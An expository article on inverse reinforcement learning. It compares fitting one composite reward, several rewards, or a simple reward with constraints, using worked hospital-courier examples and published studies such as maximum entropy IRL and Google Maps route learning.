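# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: One Composite Reward, Several Rewards, or a Simple Reward with Constraints

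## Inferring aims from behaviour: rewards, costs and constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person or animal is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a rule that scores behaviour and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high score. Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question in control theory in 1964: which quantity could a given controller be optimising? Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question to reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and researchers have since used IRL to study helicopter pilots, taxi drivers, students and mice.

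Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A designer who wants a car to merge safely onto a motorway can reward it for matching the speed of the traffic. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that this covers only one aspect of a good merge and leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, which need more tuning. Recordings of people who merge well already contain the right balance, but they don't show how the driver arrived at it. The driver may have weighed several aims against each other, or had one aim and kept to some rules. A researcher has to decide which of these to fit before any learning starts.

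### A courier in a hospital

A courier carries blood samples from a hospital's wards to its laboratory. Her state at each moment consists of where she is, what she is carrying and whether the lift is working. She chooses an action, such as turning down a corridor or calling the lift, and the next state follows with some probability (the lift may be full). A reward function r(s, a) gives a number to each state s and action a, for instance minus one for every minute on the way. The states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function make up a Markov decision process (MDP), together with a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward also depends only on these, so it cannot depend on whether the courier collected a signature ten minutes ago unless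 the state records this.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. A trajectory, written τ, is one run through the building, state by state and action by action, and its total discounted reward is

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 1 and a reward of minus one per minute, a six-minute trip has a total reward of −6. Researchers usually assume that the courier follows a policy with a high expected total. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the person whose aims the researcher wants to know. Researchers often call that person "the expert", even if she is not especially good at the task.

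In IRL, the learner is given a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and must find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, because it makes every policy equally good. Identifiability is the question of whether the data could single out the true reward, even in principle.

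Inferring the courier's aims is harder than copying her turns, but the aims are still useful when the hospital closes a corridor. A list of turns that runs through the closed corridor is useless, whereas "get there quickly, avoid the lifts" still picks out a route. Arora and Doshi give this as a main reason for learning rewards: slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function stays valid. Using a learned reward or constraint in a different environment or task, or for a different agent, is called transfer. The argument from transfer is a claim about how people's aims behave, and experiments can check it.

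### From a reward to a probability

Searching over every conceivable reward function is hopeless in a building of any size, so most methods restrict the form. The usual restriction is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a measurable property of a state or action:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

For the courier, φ₁ might count minutes and φ₂ lift rides, with the weights w₁ and w₂ recording how much she minds each. Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for tasks such as driving, where people can list what matters but find it hard to specify the trade-offs. The researcher supplies the features and the algorithm finds the weights. If the researcher omits a feature for disturbing patients, no weights will fully represent the courier's concern for them.

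Real couriers are also inconsistent, and a method that demands perfect optimality fails on the first odd detour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced perfect optimality with a probability for every trajectory:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

The probability that the demonstrator follows a given trajectory is proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's total reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of those exponentials over all the trajectories open to her, makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal total rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times.

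Suppose the courier has three routes: six minutes through the children's ward, eight by the main corridor, and nine through the basement. If her reward is minus the travel time in minutes, the model predicts that she will take the ward route on about 84 per cent of trips, the corridor on 11 per cent and the basement on 4. These percentages depend on the scale of the reward, which some versions of the model make explicit by writing exp(βR(τ)), where β measures how consistently the person optimises. With β at one half, the ward's share falls to about 63 per cent. At zero she picks routes at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the fastest route approaches 1.

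The name comes from the formula's derivation. Many probability distributions over routes would match the courier's average number of minutes and lift rides. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution with those averages, so that the model adds no preference that the averages don't support. The algorithm then fits the weights by comparing averages. If the recorded trips contain fewer lift rides on average than the model predicts, it lowers the weight on lifts and tries again until the two averages agree.

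The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later methods for such environments often use causal entropy instead, which measures the spread of the person's choices step by step as the trip unfolds.

### Costs, budgets and the price of a violation

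Now suppose that the hospital wants couriers to keep out of the children's ward. One could lower the reward for walking through it. The alternative is to leave the reward alone and keep a second account. A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with a cost function c(s, a), which measures how far behaviour breaks a constraint, and a budget d, the total cost allowed. In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the agent looks for a policy that makes

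expected total of r as large as possible, subject to expected total of c ≤ d

with both totals discounted in the same way. There can be several cost functions, each with a budget of its own.

Whether a constraint is hard or soft depends on the size of the budget, d. Let c be 1 for each pass through the ward and 0 otherwise. With d = 0, the constraint is hard. Costs are never negative, so the expected total can be zero only if the courier never passes through the ward. With d = 0.25 per trip, the constraint is soft, and the courier may cut through on one trip in four on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint can permit an action with a very high cost if the action is rare enough. That may be acceptable for a noise limit, but it is much less suitable for the motor of a robot arm, since Kushwaha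 and colleagues note that exceeding the torque limit even once can permanently damage the hardware.

Under the maximum entropy model, a hard constraint gives every trajectory that violates it a probability of zero. When the ward is closed, the route through it has zero probability, and the probabilities of the other two routes rise in proportion, to about 73 per cent for the corridor and 27 per cent for the basement. The constraint changes these probabilities without changing how much the courier dislikes each minute.

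A standard way of solving a constrained problem is to put a price on the cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it turns the two accounts into one:

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

An agent that maximises the total of this combined quantity (the Lagrangian, up to a constant that depends on the budget) is no longer constrained, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Algorithms find λ by raising it when the agent's total cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the total is well below the budget.

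If we assume the courier optimises perfectly, we can work out her penalty for going through the ward by hand. The ward saves two minutes over the corridor, so she always takes it if the penalty is below two minutes per pass and never does if it is above two. At exactly two the routes tie, and with a budget of one pass in four she does best by taking the ward on a quarter of her trips and the corridor on the rest, which averages seven and a half minutes. Always taking the ward would break the budget, and always taking the corridor would be slower. This is an example of a general result that Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman, that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise. It also shows that the penalty and the budget are different pieces of information, since with the two-minute penalty alone, taking the ward every time would be equally good.

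λ can be treated as another reward weight. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes it as the weight that converts a problem with two objectives into a problem with one. The nominal reward is a simple task reward r that the researcher takes as known, such as "minimise minutes". Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraints behind demonstrations, usually with the nominal reward given. Instead of using a separate cost and budget, a learner can fit a reward correction, a single term that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal without any constraint when added to the nominal reward.

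### Several motives, and rules on top

Suppose the hospital's log shows half of all trips going through the children's ward and half through the corridor. One courier may weigh saving time against disturbing the children and find the two routes about equally good. Or the log may combine trips by two couriers, one hurried and one considerate. Or a single courier may hurry through the ward when she is carrying samples and return by the quieter corridor when her bag is empty. People would say that all three cases involve "several motives", but they would mean something different in each.

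The oldest case is a single choice in which several motives are added together. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers choose a route by trading off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors, and represented this trade-off with one set of weights. A reward function that combines motives this way, usually as a weighted sum, is called a composite reward. Each motive keeps its own weight, and the combined reward can favour different routes in different streets.

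When people have different motives, a single set of weights is an average that may describe nobody. Ziebart and colleagues pooled data from 25 taxi drivers to learn what they called a collective utility function. Pooling was a modelling choice, not evidence that the drivers agreed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of person a separate weight vector over shared features. In its test world, one type of traveller prefers walking on grass and another prefers rocks, and the algorithm receives their paths mixed together and unlabelled.

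One person's motives can also change over time. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give the example of a mouse in a labyrinth that alternates between seeking water and going home. A single reward that combined the two aims in fixed proportions would imply that the mouse always wants both. An earlier method, in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), uses a Markov chain to determine which of several reward functions is active. The term "multi-intention IRL" commonly covers both methods in which rewards differ between people and methods in which they differ over time, but these are separate assumptions. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) first drops the assumption that all demonstrators share a reward, then the assumption that a reward stays fixed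 within a trajectory.

Whether the courier seems to alternate between rewards depends partly on what the state includes. If it records whether her bag is full, a single function can reward speed when she is carrying samples and quiet when she isn't. If it leaves out the bag, or if what changes is something nobody can record, such as how tired she is, the same behaviour looks like two alternating rewards.

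A single motive and a constraint could also explain the log. The courier may care only about saving time, and the ward may be closed to staff during the children's rest hours. Such a rule limits how someone may pursue any motive. Shah and colleagues illustrate the distinction with city drivers, who range from aggressive to cautious and choose short or scenic routes, but all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat constraints as sets of forbidden states, actions or features, including physical as well as legal limits. Their general car model allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but a particular road may forbid speeds above 100 km/h and a particular engine may manage only 4 m/s². These limits restrict what the driver can do without changing the driver's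 aim.

A motive and a hard rule respond differently to higher stakes. If the samples are urgent enough, the courier who merely dislikes disturbing children will go through the ward, while the courier who treats the closure as binding will still walk round it. A soft constraint is harder to distinguish from a motive, because a rule with a penalty for breaking it is hard to tell from a dislike of the same strength. Even a hard rule may be indistinguishable from a motive in logs of ordinary days, when the stakes never rise.

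Researchers who want to model such a courier have four main options. They can fit one composite reward, fit several rewards (one for each kind of person or phase of activity), learn constraints to go with a simple reward, or state the rules explicitly as logical conditions such as "do this before that". Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward with constraints is often the more succinct description. The options can also be combined, as in the method of Shah and colleagues, which uses shared constraints and separate aims. The options differ on four points: what a single reward can express, what demonstrations can reveal, how well each method performs in the environment where it was trained, and what happens to the learned reward or constraint in a new environment.

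## The case for one learned reward

The courier can take only one route at a time, so her motives, however many she has, must combine to produce a single choice. A weighted sum is the simplest way to represent this. The ratio of any two weights is the rate at which she trades one motive against another. If the reward subtracts 1 for each minute and 3 for each lift ride, she will walk up to three extra minutes to avoid the lift.

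These rates are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently state the right weights for driving.

### Why matching the averages is enough

Many sets of weights explain the same demonstrations, so a learner may never find the true ones. Abbeel and Ng proved that it can perform as well as the expert anyway. Let μᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of feature i under a policy π, for example the expected number of lift rides. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward V(π) is the same weighted sum of these feature totals:

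V(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

Now compare the expert E with a learned policy π. The gap between their values is the weight vector multiplied by the difference in feature totals, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of such a product:

|V(E) − V(π)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(E) − μ(π)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Abbeel and Ng scale the reward so that the absolute weights sum to at most 1, which keeps ‖w‖ at or below 1. So if the feature totals of the two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε. This bound holds for every reward in the class, because the only condition on the weights is that ‖w‖ is at most 1.

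Suppose the courier averages 7 minutes and 0.30 lift rides per trip, and a learned policy averages 7.1 minutes and 0.25 rides. The distance between these pairs is about 0.11. If her true weights are −0.6 per minute and −0.4 per ride, the policy does 0.04 worse than she does. Other weights would change this gap, but it would never exceed the distance of about 0.11.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to a collection. Then it looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. The learner can then mix the collected policies, picking one at random at the start of each run, so that its average feature totals come within ε of the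 expert's.

The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations sufficient for the method both grow only slightly faster than the number of features, and neither depends on the number of states. The bound on demonstrations is very cautious. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style in a driving simulator with 15 features.

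One of them drove in five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the learned policy reproduced each style. The careful driver's weights included −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right lane, while the driver who tried to hit other cars had +0.234 for a collision. The proof covers only the policy's performance, not whether the weights match the driver's motives. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane for two minutes, and the algorithm returned weights of −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the demonstration showed that the driver minded the right lane more than the left.

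### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Different mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues' exponential formula provides one. Under that formula, the weights that make the recorded trips most probable also make the model's feature averages equal the recorded averages.

Listing every route to compute those averages would take far too long, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm instead gives each place s a number Z(s), which is the sum of exp(total reward) over all routes from s to the destination. When each action has a single outcome, it repeats four steps:

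1. Work backwards from the destination, where Z is 1. For every other place, compute Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), where s′ is the place that action a leads to.
2. Turn these numbers into a policy. The probability of action a in s is exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).
3. Work forwards from the start, passing probability from place to place according to the policy. Adding up the expected visits, and multiplying them by the features, gives the model's average total for each feature.
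4. Change each weight by a small multiple of the recorded average minus the model's average. Return to step 1 with the new weights.

On 100 logged trips, the courier goes through the children's ward 50 times (six minutes per trip), along the main corridor 37 times (eight minutes) and through the basement 13 times (nine minutes). The features are minutes and passes through the ward. If the algorithm starts with weights of −1 per minute and 0 per pass, the model predicts an average of 0.84 passes and 6.35 minutes per trip, whereas the logged trips average 0.50 passes and 7.13 minutes. The first update therefore lowers the weight on ward passes. It also reduces the penalty per minute, but later updates reverse this. The model's averages match the logged ones when the weights reach about −1.05 per minute and −1.79 per pass. On this reading, the courier would walk about 1.7 extra minutes to avoid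 the ward.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches the best fit. At that fit, the model's average feature values match those of the demonstrations, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

Ziebart and colleagues described the roads around Pittsburgh with 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 test trips, their model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the taxi driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The researchers could also convert the learned weights into time, giving the penalty for a hard left turn or a mile of local road in seconds.

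### Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network

The courier may dislike lifts only when she is carrying samples. A weighted sum can represent this only if the researcher thinks to supply a feature for "in a lift while carrying samples". A neural network can learn such combinations without being given that feature. Abbeel and Ng left non-linear rewards as an open problem.

Steps 1 to 3 work as before, since they need only a number for each action and it doesn't matter where the number comes from. Step 4 now changes the network's parameters, θ, in the direction

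Σ (D_E(s, a) − D_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. D_E is how often the demonstrators take an action on average, D_θ is how often the model expects them to, and ∇r_θ is the change in parameters that raises that action's reward fastest. If couriers use a corridor more than the model predicts, the update pushes the corridor's reward up. For a weighted sum, ∇r_θ is just the list of features, which gives back the original step 4.

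The drawbacks of a neural reward are that training can stop at a mediocre fit and that single parameters no longer represent motives. The guarantee for weighted sums of known features doesn't carry over directly either. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn against reading the raw size of a neural reward as an economic value. They propose using a weighted sum for the features whose trade-offs matter and a network for the rest. Penalties during training can stop the network from capturing effects that the weighted sum should explain.

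Robots with continuous movements raise a further difficulty, because no computer can work backwards through every possible position. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which the learner trains a network to give demonstrations lower costs than other trajectories, then improves a policy against those costs. The learner adds the new policy's trajectories to the training data and repeats both stages until the policy imitates the expert reliably. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods from the maximum entropy family now learn rewards from pixels and handle continuous control.

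### Google Maps and its 360 million parameters

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted route-planning rewards to 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. They believed this was the largest published IRL study in a real-world setting, and Tran and colleagues (2026) still use it as their example of planning at this scale. The trips came from a two-week period, and the researchers split them by date into training and evaluation data. An average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

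Maximum entropy IRL was slow on such a network and sometimes unstable. Roads contain loops, so there are infinitely many routes to any destination. If the penalties for using roads are too small, the number of routes grows with length faster than their probabilities shrink, and Z grows without limit. Barnes and colleagues therefore applied the probabilistic model only to the first few decisions after leaving the driver's recorded path, and assumed the best route from there on. Using ten probabilistic steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 per cent faster than with the original algorithm.

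They compared several forms of reward with a hand-tuned baseline of predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The results below show the share of trips in nine test cities on which the highest-reward route exactly matched the traveller's route.

| Reward | Parameters (worldwide) | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
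| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One parameter per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus one parameter per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The form of the reward mattered far more than the choice of IRL algorithm. With the same combined reward, the new algorithm beat the next-best one by only about 0.2 percentage points for cars. Most of the gain over the baseline came from giving each road segment its own parameter, but this per-segment reward was overconfident when used alone. It assigned much lower probabilities than the weighted sum did to the routes people took, and adding the network corrected this.

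Worldwide, the combined reward raised exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The researchers report a relative gain of 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers, for which they had no worldwide data. Exact matching is a demanding measure because one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

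The largest per-road parameters reflected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, and the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers kept using the road. The fitted reward gave that segment a large positive term, which offset the penalty. In Spokane, the map listed a stretch blocked by flexible posts as drivable, and the fitted reward gave it a large negative term.

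Both numbers correct for errors in the map, a false prohibition in Nottingham and missing posts in Spokane, so neither describes what drivers want. A single reward could absorb both errors without anyone having to identify them first. This is useful to a company that wants good routes, but it can mislead anyone who reads the parameters as preferences. Barnes and colleagues picked their examples by looking for the largest terms, so we can't tell from them what a typical per-road parameter contains. Such a parameter is also useless on any other road, which is one reason the researchers decided against saving compute by training in a small area and deploying the result everywhere.

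The study's trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so many drivers were probably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. If anything, this should have helped the old system's score, but it also makes the fitted reward a less reliable record of what drivers want. Tran and colleagues raise this objection and class the evidence as "emerging", partly because the evaluation is proprietary. They also call the study a preprint, although it appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, mentions improvements in live tests with users but gives no separate figures for them.

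### When several rewards are evidence about one

Another argument for a single reward comes from rewards written by hand. An engineer who tunes a robot's reward for several homes often finds that a change which fixes its behaviour in one kitchen spoils it in the next. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the engineer write a separate reward for each environment, but treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

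Their method, independent reward design, assumes that the engineer is good but imperfect at this job. If the true reward is θ, the probability that she writes the reward θ̃ for environment M is

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ))

where ξ is the robot's best trajectory in M according to θ̃, R(ξ; θ) is how good that trajectory really is, and β measures the engineer's reliability. Multiplying these probabilities across environments, together with a prior, gives a distribution over the true reward. In a new environment, the robot plans with the average of that distribution.

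The formula depends only on the behaviour that each reward produces. Someone who writes a reward for a hospital wing without lifts can give lifts any weight, because that weight doesn't affect behaviour there. The method therefore infers nothing from it, and learns about lifts from the wings that have them. Two rewards can have conflicting weights and still fit the same true reward.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people in simple grid worlds and with 60 people who adjusted a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a person, a vase and a table, and participants set the weights with sliders. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward lost by not behaving optimally. Participants rated the separate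 process as much easier.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each separate problem was as hard as the joint one. The time saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

In the experiment, the researchers chose a true reward, computed the best path for it, and asked participants to reproduce that path, so a common reward existed by design. The results are good evidence that people's partial descriptions can combine into one reward when one exists, but they can't show whether a person's aims at home and at work share a single reward.

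### Why researchers keep to one reward

Abbeel and Ng justified learning a reward by citing an assumption behind all of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The broader claim that maximising a single reward can express any goal is known as the reward hypothesis. Barnes and colleagues had a more practical reason. They could compute each road segment's reward once, store it, and let an ordinary route-finding program search for the best path to any destination. A policy would need separate instructions for every destination, which in a simple table multiplies the number of parameters by the number of states.

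When a single reward is a weighted sum, it also makes every trade-off between motives explicit. If the courier's employer thinks the courier should give up more than 1.7 minutes for the children's quiet, the employer has only one number to change. Rules need not be an obstacle in practice, since ordinary IRL can recover constraints as penalties in some tests.

A single reward also fits the existing tools. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents most IRL algorithms as variations on one loop of two linked steps, and the researcher can replace the planner or the form of the reward without redesigning the rest. Islam calls a single reward for all demonstrations the field's standard assumption. A researcher who drops it has to decide how many rewards there are and which one produced each piece of behaviour.

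## The case for several rewards

A single reward can match a group's averages exactly and still predict that the group's members will mostly do something none of them ever does, as an example with four routes shows.

### A favourite route that nobody took

Staff at the hospital can spend a short break in four ways. The left corridor leads to the coffee machine, and the right corridor leads to the mail room. The middle passage has a kiosk that offers a smaller coffee and part of the mail, each worth 0.6 as much as the full version. Staff can also stay where they are. Half of them always go left, and the other half always go right.

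A researcher who doesn't know this fits one maximum entropy reward, w₁ × coffee + w₂ × mail. The recorded trips average 0.5 coffee and 0.5 mail. Coffee and mail play symmetrical parts in the data, so both weights take the same value, w. The model's probabilities are then proportional to exp(w) for left, exp(w) for right, exp(1.2w) for the middle and 1 for staying. At the best fit, the model's average for coffee equals the recorded average:

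(exp(w) + 0.6 exp(1.2w)) / (2 exp(w) + exp(1.2w) + 1) = 0.5

Multiplying out cancels exp(w) and leaves 0.1 exp(1.2w) = 0.5. So exp(1.2w) = 5, and w = ln 5 / 1.2, or about 1.34. The terms for the four routes are 3.82, 3.82, 5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 13.65, gives the model's predictions.

| Route | Coffee | Mail | Share of trips | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
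| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The averages match, since 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.50, but the model's top-ranked route is one nobody took. No other weights would fix this. Left and right can beat staying only if both weights are positive. Left beats the middle only if w₁ is more than 1.5 times w₂, and right beats the middle only if w₂ is more than 1.5 times w₁, which can't both be true. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds because it compares the learned policy with the group's average, but a coffee drinker who followed the model would get half as much coffee as before.

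The researcher can repair the fit by adding a third feature, which is 1 if a route offers both coffee and mail and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5 for coffee, 5 for mail and −10 for "both", the model gives left and right a probability of almost exactly 0.50 each and the middle less than 0.0001. However, this reward describes someone who likes coffee and mail equally and hates getting them together. Nobody at the hospital is like that, and the coffee drinkers don't care about mail. If the hospital opened a fifth route with a full coffee and all the mail, the coffee drinkers would like it as much as the left corridor, but the model with the repaired reward predicts that almost nobody would use it.

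### Sorting demonstrations by motive

If the log recorded the motive behind each trip, the researcher could fit the coffee trips and the mail trips separately. Logs rarely do. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, treated the motives as missing data and used expectation maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing the missing data and refitting the model. It works as follows:

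1. Choose the number of rewards, K. Give each reward random weights and a share ρ of the demonstrations.
2. For each demonstration τᵢ and each reward j, compute the probability that reward j produced it: zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ P(τᵢ | reward j) / Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ | reward k).
3. Refit each reward with ordinary IRL, counting τᵢ as a fraction zᵢⱼ of a demonstration. Set each share ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all demonstrations.
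4. Return to step 2 and continue until the assignments settle.

Suppose K is 2 and fitting the staff's trips starts with two rewards that hardly differ. Reward A has a weight of 1 on coffee and 0.5 on mail, and reward B has the reverse. Reward A makes a left trip only somewhat more likely than reward B does, so step 2 assigns each left trip to A with a probability of 62 per cent. Refitting A mostly to left trips raises its weight on coffee, so this probability rises to 71 per cent after the first refit, then to 83, 95 and over 99 per cent in later rounds. By then, reward A gives the left corridor a probability of 90 per cent and the middle passage 8 per cent, and further rounds push the middle passage's probability towards zero.

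Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated traveller avoided the puddles and another ignored them. The algorithm received 12 unlabelled paths, five from the first traveller and seven from the second, and sorted them correctly. It split ambiguous paths between groups. The researchers had allowed five rewards, which was more than needed, but this did no harm here because the five led to only two distinct policies and three copies of them.

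In another experiment, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, either avoiding or hitting other cars, and either staying on the road or not minding leaving it. Given a new drive by someone who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road, a learner that had sorted the earlier drives performed better than one that pooled them all and one that used only the new drive. Because the researchers assigned the styles, the test shows that sorting helps when distinct motives exist, but not how often ordinary drivers have them.

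Babeş-Vroman and colleagues showed that when a robot must act before it knows which reward applies, its best policy maximises the average of the rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a robot fetches things for a member of staff who is equally likely to want coffee or mail. Going left is worth 1 or 0, depending on what the person wants, so it is worth 0.5 on average. The middle passage is worth 0.6 either way, so it is the best choice until the robot is more than 60 per cent sure what the person wants. The robot should use the blended reward to make this decision, even though that reward is a poor predictor of what the staff do.

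These methods usually learn each reward separately, even if the people behind them differ in their aims but follow the same rules.

### Poor starting points

EM works by improving a starting guess, so it can get stuck. If both rewards in the staff example start with identical weights, every trip is equally likely to belong to either. Refitting gives both rewards the weight 1.34 on coffee and mail, and the next round changes nothing. Random starting weights avoid an exact tie, but they can still lead to a poor solution. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that some of these solutions have a good likelihood but bad rewards, so running EM many times and keeping the run with the best likelihood doesn't guarantee good rewards.

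Their remedy is to sort the demonstrations before doing any IRL. The algorithm adds up the features along each trajectory, groups trajectories with similar totals with an ordinary clustering method, and fits a reward to each group. EM then starts from these rewards. For the staff, the totals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the clustering immediately separates the coffee drinkers from the mail collectors. On a benchmark where simulated travellers with different terrain preferences cross a grid, this warm start improved the grouping, and EM needed very few rounds.

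Snoswell and colleagues also proved that the starting point is nearly optimal if the groups are far enough apart and the clustering puts most trajectories in the right group. The distance from optimal falls exponentially as the gap between groups grows, down to a level set by the clustering mistakes. "Nearly optimal" here means only that another round of EM would barely change the assignments, and the proof doesn't show that the rewards are the true ones. The researchers also found distinct driving styles in GPS records from taxis in Porto, where passengers may ask for the cheapest route or the fastest. The drivers' actual aims are unknown, so nobody can check the recovered rewards the way they could on the benchmark.

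### How many rewards?

The spare rewards in the puddle test became harmless copies, but in other methods the wrong number of rewards harms the results. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested Ess-InfoGAIL on five simulated robots. Ess-InfoGAIL is a neural method that needs a fixed number of motives and a few labelled demonstrations. They trained three or six expert policies for each robot and recorded 100 demonstrations from each policy. The scores below measure how well the recovered groups match the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

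| Robot | True number | Ess-InfoGAIL with 3 | With 6 | With 12 | Clustering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when it was given the true number of motives. With too few, it mixed the leftover experts' demonstrations into the other groups. With too many, it had to use every motive, so it split demonstrations that belonged together. The last column shows Mone and colleagues' proposed method. It learns which trajectories have similar movements, groups them without a preset number of groups, and only then fits a reward to each group.

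Bayesian methods can infer the number of rewards. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) was a first step. It gives each demonstration its own reward and relates the rewards through a shared prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups and makes a demonstration more likely to join a larger one.

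Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas. Suppose there are M demonstrations and the algorithm is reassigning one of them. If Mₖ of the others currently belong to reward k, the prior probabilities are

P(join reward k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

P(start a new reward) = α / (M − 1 + α)

where α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The algorithm multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstration under that reward, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws an assignment at random. It adds a reward when a demonstration starts a new one and deletes any reward that has no demonstrations left. In the version by Bighashdel and colleagues, all the rewards share a neural network that extracts features, and each has a smaller network of its own on top.

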